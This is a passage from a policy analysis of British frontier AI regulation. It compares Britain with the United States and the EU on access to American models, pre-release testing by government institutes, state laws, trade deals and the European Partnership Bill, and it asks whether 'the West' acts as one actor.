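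Britain lost access even though it had passed no frontier law and had refused to sign the Paris declaration. A defender of Reynolds could argue that these events still prove his point, since access depends on Washington's goodwill and a British law might use it up. JD Vance had warned foreign governments in 2025 against tightening the rules on American companies. But the reasons American officials gave were about American security, and the EU did no worse with binding rules in force, since its cybersecurity agency was testing leading American models that September.

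GovAI's researchers concluded that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that Britain

- negotiate guarantees of access between governments, instead of relying on commercial contracts
- record the loss of frontier AI as a risk in national registers and in the terms on which public bodies buy technology
- concentrate on running frontier AI locally, to guard against a "foreign kill switch"
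- invest in the AI skills that a medium-sized country can afford
- keep spending on basic cyber security

Open-weight models are easy to run locally. For closed ones, the developer would have to let a copy leave its data centres, and the US government might have to license the export. An agreement between governments could cover both, but Britain would have to offer something in return. The institute's test results are probably its best offer, because Washington also wants to know what new models can do. Woodward and Rogoyski also warn the countries that dominate AI that restrictions can push others to build alternatives. The possibility that the United States would deny its GPS signal was enough to make Europe pay for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo.

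### The institute's early access

Officials fear that the institute could lose its early access to American tools if Britain creates a new regulator. The fear has some basis, since companies may show the institute less if a regulator can act on its findings. Early access also matters a lot to the government, because ministers would much rather learn what a tool can do before it is released. The institute recently found, for example, that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours.

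*From Turing to Tomorrow*, like the business committee, recommends a separate regulator, and it compares the institute to the National Cyber Security Centre. Companies already tell the centre about break-ins for which the Information Commissioner could fine them. They do so partly because the centre has promised not to share their confidential information with the Commissioner without their consent. The institute could make the same promise, though the regulator would then have to find some problems itself.

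A legal right to examine models would replace access that the developers or the White House can end at any time. But it might make access shallower, because companies might provide only what the law required. The best law would therefore set a minimum and keep the voluntary arrangements that go beyond it.

Such a law would not have solved the whole problem in September. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a duty on companies selling in Britain would not have applied to it. The duty could have applied to Opus 5.5 if British customers were able to buy that model. Anthropic would then have had to choose between obeying British law, following the White House's request and leaving Britain out of the launch. This conflict is the strongest case for the officials' fear, and only an understanding with Washington could prevent it.

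### Selling on Parliament's terms

Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, even if it has no power over a laboratory in California. It already does so for foreign cars and medicines. The company that owns the laboratory can refuse to sell in Britain, so the strength of Byrne's argument depends on how much the British market is worth to it.

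The EU has tested whether regulation reduces access to the best models, but its market is much larger than Britain's, with about 450 million people to Britain's 70 million and an economy roughly five times the size. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI has since signed the Code of Practice, as have most of its large American rivals.

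Despite its size, however, the EU had to wait for more models than Britain did, and companies have blamed other EU laws besides data protection. Markeviciute lists the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, among the rules that companies cite most often. Apple cited the act in 2024 when it withheld new AI features from iPhones in the EU, and British owners got them months before EU owners did.

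Britain has less bargaining power than the EU, so the extra cost of British rules matters more. A developer that has written a safety framework and a model report for the EU's AI Office could send the same documents to London for almost nothing, and would have little reason to give up British sales. Leaving would also upset customers elsewhere, because an international bank with its head office in London does not want a supplier it cannot use there. If Britain had a separate rulebook with its own definitions and a waiting period, some companies would probably launch there later.

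The American government's reaction is harder to predict than the companies'. It might treat even a modest British law as an attack on American firms, though it would have trouble objecting to the contents. On 9 October President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, which is one of the duties that Byrne's committee wants in British law.

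## Whether Britain is closer to the United States or the EU, and whether "the West" is one actor

Britain gets its best AI models from American companies, but its policy on those models need not follow American policy. How close the two countries are depends on the area of policy and on whether Britain is compared with the US federal government or with individual states. California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, while the Trump administration has tried to stop states from doing so.

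### Federal promises and state laws

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report to the federal government. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That June, his administration renamed the Commerce Department's US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The renamed centre continued to test models. By June 2026 it had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as well as older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CSIS. *LLMs on Lockdown*, a newsletter article by the pseudonymous writer Jordamøn (2026), reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on unreleased models.

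Federal policy nearly became much stricter that spring. In April Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of flaws in major operating systems by itself. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order under which models like this would have to be "proven safe" before release. He compared the idea to drug approval. But the order Trump issued in June only set up a voluntary review, in which companies can give the government access to a model before releasing it.

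The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. It contains the promises about safety teams and outside evaluations that developers are due to keep by the end of the year. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to the dates.

The binding rules in the United States come from the states. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (S.B. 53) in September 2025. New York enacted the RAISE Act that December, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since approved a bill that goes further than either by requiring developers to use outside evaluators.

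The Trump administration has fought these laws. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended limiting AI funding for states with burdensome rules. In December 2025 an executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override them. Congress has resisted so far, and in 2025 the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1.

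### Binding law on developers

| | Britain | California (S.B. 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation that brings a model under the rules | No rules | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission |
| Written safety framework | Voluntary | Developer must publish it | Developer must publish it | Required of companies that signed the Code |
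| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | No duty | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Outside evaluators | Voluntary | Developer must say whether it used any | Developer must say whether it used any | Usually required under the Code |
| Whistleblower rules written for AI | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The American laws are narrower than the EU's. The training compute used for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is well over the EU's threshold but less than two-fifths of California's. California also limits its heaviest duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

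The EU and California also define incidents differently. The EU's Code covers an AI agent that cuts off a town's water without injuring anyone. In California a developer probably would not have to report this, because the state's definition focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk.

Britain is closest to the US federal government on binding law, since neither has a statute on frontier models. But American developers must also obey state law, so OpenAI and Anthropic have more legal duties at home in California than in Britain. The AI clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let British ministers order tests of a model linked to essential services, a power Congress has not given federal officials. This would move Britain away from the US federal position and some way towards the EU.

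### Testing before release

Britain and the United States test models in nearly the same way. In each country, a government institute examines models under agreements with their developers but cannot license or block them. The two institutes signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2024, and later that year they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They published joint reports on the models' abilities in biology, cyber attack and software development.

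In the EU, developers do the routine testing and the authorities can check it, but no European body examines each important new model before release.

Britain is closer to the United States on testing than on any other measure. The main difference is in the consequences of refusing. A developer that refuses the British institute risks criticism from ministers, while one that refuses CAISI has to consider that the Commerce Department, which oversees it, also runs the export controls that cut off foreign users from Anthropic's best models in June.

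Despite the similarity, the United States and Britain have not always cooperated. In September the White House tried to keep new models from the British institute. It reversed course in October, which The Straits Times described as a softer American stance on international safety work.

### Security or rights

Britain removed "safety" from its AI institute's name and dropped bias from its remit four months before the United States renamed its own institute. In its AI Action Plan, the US government told its standards agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. CSIS counted 55 uses of the word "security" in the plan.

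EU law covers security too, but it also treats violations of fundamental rights as a systemic risk that a frontier developer may have to assess. British policy on frontier models is closer to the American position on this point, though for ordinary AI it is closer to the European one because British equality and data protection laws resemble the EU's.

Andy Burnham's speeches have diverged from Trump's, however, as they did at the UN in September. On AI, Burnham sounds more like Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, than like Trump, but his government's policy on compulsory testing is still the same as Trump's.

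### The Tech Prosperity Deal

Trump and Keir Starmer signed the UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal in September 2025, during Trump's state visit to Britain. It is a memorandum of understanding, so neither government can enforce it in court. According to Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, it covered nuclear energy, quantum technology, joint AI research, exports of data centres and AI models, and work on common AI policy and standards. The deal also named the British and American institutes as partners in measuring what advanced models can do. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave announced £31 billion of investment alongside it, mostly in data centres and other AI infrastructure.

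Within three months, newspapers reported that Washington had suspended the deal, for reasons that had little to do with AI. American officials objected to British rules on farm products, the enforcement of online safety law, and the Digital Services Tax, a 2% levy on the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users.

Talks restarted in February 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Kirkwood cites, but the two sides remained stuck on the tax and on online safety. OpenAI pulled out of its part of the investment in April. *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026) reports that the British government said in August it was willing to discuss the tax, after the Trump administration warned that its threat of 100% tariffs was "not a bluff". In late October Kirkwood still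 called the deal's revival partial and its future uncertain.

The deal would not have stopped Britain from regulating frontier AI, but its history makes ministers' caution easier to understand. The United States held up the technology agreement over a tax and a law it disliked, and a frontier AI law would give American negotiators something else to object to.

Security cooperation has continued regardless. In September 2026 the British Ministry of Defence and the US Department of Defense announced a partnership on AI and autonomous systems. Its aims include protecting critical infrastructure and building systems that the two armed forces can use together (Business Quarter, *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure*, 2026).

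Britain has also been seeking a technology agreement with the EU. *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU* (Martuscelli, 2026) reports that Peter Kyle, by then business secretary, suggested in June 2026 that the two sides explore a partnership like the American deal. At a summit in Brussels on 20 November, they agreed to launch a Digital Partnership in 2027. It could cover AI safety, quantum computing and digital wallets, but they have not yet settled how it will work, according to *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* (Shepherd, 2026). They also promised to work together on safe and responsible AI before Britain takes over the G20 presidency, according to *FAQ* (Edwicker, 2026), a summary for the pro-European campaign group Best for Britain.

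Britain's technology agreements therefore lean towards the United States, though the largest has stalled, while its trade agreements, which are legally binding, lean towards the EU. None of these agreements sets rules for frontier developers.

### The European Partnership Bill

At the same November summit, Britain and the EU concluded agreements on food standards, emissions trading and a youth experience scheme, according to the House of Commons Library's *UK–EU summit agreements 2026* (2026). The food and emissions agreements involve "dynamic alignment", which the Cabinet Office's *‘Cutting Costs’ (European Partnership) Bill* (2026) defines as "applying the same rules, at the same time, on an ongoing basis". If the EU lowers the permitted level of a pesticide in apples, for example, Britain will generally have to lower its own. The House of Lords European Affairs Committee's *Dynamic alignment*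 (2026) called this a fundamental change in Britain's relationship with the EU.

The government introduced the *European Partnership Bill* on 26 November to give ministers the powers they need to implement "partnership treaties", which clause 1 limits to the food and emissions agreements. When one of these treaties requires Britain to apply an EU rule, ministers could write it into British law through regulations. In some cases they could instead designate the EU text itself, which would then have effect in Britain along with later amendments.

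Neither treaty concerns AI, so the bill would not bring the AI Act into British law. But clause 11 provides a process for adding further treaties. To apply the AI Act this way,

1. Britain and the EU would have to negotiate a treaty in which Britain agreed to follow the Act.
2. Ministers would have to put the treaty before Parliament under the usual procedure, which allows the Commons to delay ratification.
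3. They would have to designate it as a partnership treaty under clause 11.
4. They would then have to make regulations giving effect to the Act's provisions.

Neither government has proposed such a treaty. At the summit they described cooperation on technology as "safeguarding our regulatory autonomy", which suggests that they expect to keep separate rules. Electricity is a more likely next candidate. In May the law firm Osborne Clarke, in *The UK King's Speech* (2026), expected an electricity agreement to be among the first the bill covered, but it is missing from clause 1. The firm also expected that Britain could use the bill to follow EU rules in other sectors over time, which the text allows.

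Britain also has less to gain from alignment on AI than on food. Food exports have to pass checks at the EU border, and aligned standards remove most of them. Language models reach European customers over the internet, so there are no border checks to remove. A British developer selling one in the EU has to follow the AI Act with or without a treaty, and a treaty would require it to follow the Act at home too.

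The Conservatives tabled an amendment to block the bill at its main Commons debate on 7 December. Self (2026) reported in *Conservatives move to block Burnham’s EU bill in commons vote* that they called the bill "a blank cheque which commits the UK to accept future EU laws". Tom Tugendhat, the shadow foreign secretary, said that the deal "binds us to rules we won't write". Burnham answered that the deal respected Labour's promise not to rejoin the customs union or single market or restore freedom of movement.

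Tugendhat's objection is stronger for AI than for food. The EU amended the AI Act within two years of passing it and will probably amend it again as models change. Britain would have to accept each amendment without a vote, although its institute has far more technical staff than the AI Office's evaluation unit.

The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 already gives ministers a smaller power to bring British product rules into line with some EU standards, as Osborne Clarke points out. They might use it for AI inside a machine or a toy, but a law about products would be a poor fit for a general-purpose model that companies access through the cloud.

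British law overall is therefore much closer to EU law than to US law, and the European Partnership Bill would bring it closer still. This alignment does not cover frontier AI. At present, the most a British minister can do to align it is copy EU duties voluntarily in a British bill, which needs no treaty.

### Follower, drifter or separate model

Critics of the government often argue that Britain follows Washington. Kirkwood finds signs that Burnham may make concessions to appease Trump, and asks whether Britain will trade away its powers over digital companies for closer ties. In 2025 David Meyer of Fortune described the institute's change of name similarly. There is some direct evidence that Britain has tried to please the Americans. PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) reports that British diplomats assured Trump officials, days before Burnham took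 office, that he would not target American technology companies. The reassurance and the talks about the Digital Services Tax show that American pressure affects British technology policy.

The evidence is weaker for frontier AI in particular. Britain chose testing over legislation in 2023, while the Biden administration was imposing reporting duties that Britain did not have. The two countries' policies became alike mostly because Trump abandoned those duties. Britain also renamed its institute before the United States renamed its own. American pressure may well help explain why Labour has not introduced its bill, but it cannot explain why Britain relied on voluntary testing to begin with.

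Elle Smith argues the opposite in UnHerd. She presents the AI clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill as a sweeping new power over foreign companies, and the picture caption above her article reads "The UK is following in the EU's regulatory footsteps". The clause does resemble the AI Office's powers to demand information and evaluate models, and the law it amends comes from an EU directive. But the clause depends on a model's connection to essential services, and Jonathan Reynolds rejected a general testing duty six weeks after ministers tabled the clause. Any drift towards the EU is confined to cybersecurity.

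Prime ministers prefer to say that Britain has its own model. Starmer said in January 2025 that Britain controlled its own regulation and would "go our own way", by testing and understanding AI before regulating it. Burnham describes Britain as an "honest broker" between the major powers. His government has also tried to build this role through smaller agreements. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in November, the two countries promised to work more closely on computing power, defence, AI security and international governance. In September, Britain had not joined the call for mandatory checks that Norway helped to launch.

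Starmer's description was more accurate in 2023 than it is now. Britain was the first country to build a government laboratory for frontier models, but the United States has since built one that works in much the same way. Britain is still distinctive in having no binding law on developers to back its testing. In the United States, state laws impose some duties that the federal government does not, and the EU has its own statute.

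On frontier AI, Britain is closer to the United States, specifically the Trump administration, than to the EU. Both governments rely on voluntary testing, emphasise security and have no frontier AI statute. Britain is closer to the EU on almost every other kind of law that affects an AI company, including data protection. This conclusion is less certain than it would have been a year ago. A working AI clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill or a new federal law in the United States would weaken it.

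### Where Western governments act together

If Britain sits between the United States and the EU, the three may not belong in one category. Writers on AI policy often treat them as one actor, "the West", especially when comparing them with China. The label is useful only if knowing that a government belongs to the West helps predict what it will do.

The label "the West" fits shared testing fairly well. Ten members, not including China, founded an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In the network's first joint exercise, member institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and compared their results. Seemingly minor differences, such as how a tester set up the model, could change the results, so governments need to agree on methods before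 they can rely on one another's tests. Members have since run similar exercises on other languages and on AI agents. The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, and the British institute now coordinates it.

Kenya and Singapore are not Western by any usual definition, and Japan and South Korea are only sometimes counted as Western. The group is better described as the United States, its allies and a few friendly countries. The companies involved follow the same pattern. Developers in California give the British institute early access to their models, but the institute has to wait for Chinese developers to release theirs.

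Security alliances are the strongest ground for the label "the West". The Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026) describes NATO as the foundation of collective defence for Britain and 23 EU countries, and the United States is the alliance's strongest member. Ministers also proposed a limit on sharing information abroad for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would allow sharing only with European partners and the Five Eyes, a group close to the traditional meaning of "the West", and would exclude Japan and South Korea, with which Britain tests AI models.

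Britain, the EU and the United States cooperate on AI supply chains with countries outside the West. All three have signed Pax Silica, an American initiative launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI infrastructure from countries that Washington trusts. Its 24 signatories also include India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan (ANI, 2026, *US State Department to pilot AI supply chain platform in Panama*). Britain and Germany also signed a separate American statement endorsing a "pro-growth, pro-innovation" approach to regulating AI. Germany saw no contradiction in signing, although it had already agreed to binding EU rules on frontier developers.

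### Where the label fails

Britain, the United States and the EU are all Western, but their laws on frontier AI differ. The EU has a statute, while Britain and the United States have voluntary agreements at national level. Whether a government is Western is also a poor guide to whether it will sign an international text. Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration of February 2025, which the EU and China signed. A year later, all four signed a text in New Delhi.

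The United States does not act as one unit either. The federal government has created a task force to sue states over laws that resemble the EU's. On the core duties that CSIS found in both the EU's Code and the state bills, California legislators are closer to EU officials than to the White House.

Jordamøn argued in May 2026 that Washington and Brussels were converging, because both wanted to examine the most powerful models. The order that followed in June was voluntary, contrary to the prediction that Washington would make this mandatory. But the two governments did converge in wanting to know the same things about the same handful of companies.

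The American treatment of allies is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the idea of "the West" as one actor. A government that expected Western solidarity to guarantee access to frontier models was wrong twice in four months, first over the export controls of June 2026 and then over Mythos 5.1 in September.

### China as the contrast

Published comparisons support treating "the West" as one actor more on the purposes of AI policy than on the strictness of regulation. In *Digital Empires* (2023), Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, describes an American approach to digital technology driven by markets, a European one driven by rights and a Chinese one driven by the state. She thus separates the United States from the EU, and she devotes much of the book to their conflicts over data, competition and tax.

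*Governing artificial intelligence in China and the European Union* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2023) found that China's strategy gave priority to innovation and, more recently, to "common prosperity", while the EU emphasised protecting fundamental rights. The Trump administration's emphasis on winning the AI race has something in common with China's emphasis on innovation.

Because China requires security assessments, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public faces more state control before launch there than in the EU, and more in the EU than in Britain. It is therefore inaccurate to describe the West as either the side that regulates AI or the side that leaves it alone.

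China and the West differ more clearly in the content of their rules. The Chinese measures require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". No Western government requires a chatbot to support the ruling party. The United States has come closest to imposing political conditions, with Trump's rules against ideological bias in the AI that federal agencies buy, but a company can refuse those terms and still sell to the public.

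### The best case for the label

The best reason to keep the label "the West" is that Western governments are bound by their own laws and that companies and citizens can oppose them openly. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice and published its reasons. Newsom vetoed California's first frontier AI bill in 2024 after companies campaigned against it. A small privacy group in Vienna delayed Meta's plan to train models on European users' posts. In China, a company that publicly rejected the government's AI rules would be taking a far greater risk.

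The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tests this argument. Jordamøn recounts that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to loosen its safeguards for military use. Punishing a company for its safety rules makes the US government look more like China's, which weakens the case for the label. Yet Anthropic kept its safeguards and went on selling its models, and by May several federal agencies wanted access to Mythos.

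Bradford also thinks the contest between democracies and authoritarian states matters more in the long run than the dispute between the United States and the EU, and she wants the two to work together. Her argument allows for large differences in how they regulate. Governments that share intelligence and answer to courts and voters can settle disputes more easily. Washington and London did so when the White House dropped its objection to British testing within weeks.

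This is a good reason to use the label "the West" when the subject is military cooperation, surveillance or political censorship, but the label is a poor guide to rules for frontier developers. A Chinese diplomat could not negotiate an international limit on dangerous models with "the West" as a single party, because the EU can bind companies that sell in its market, the White House can bind American exporters, and Britain at present can bind neither group.
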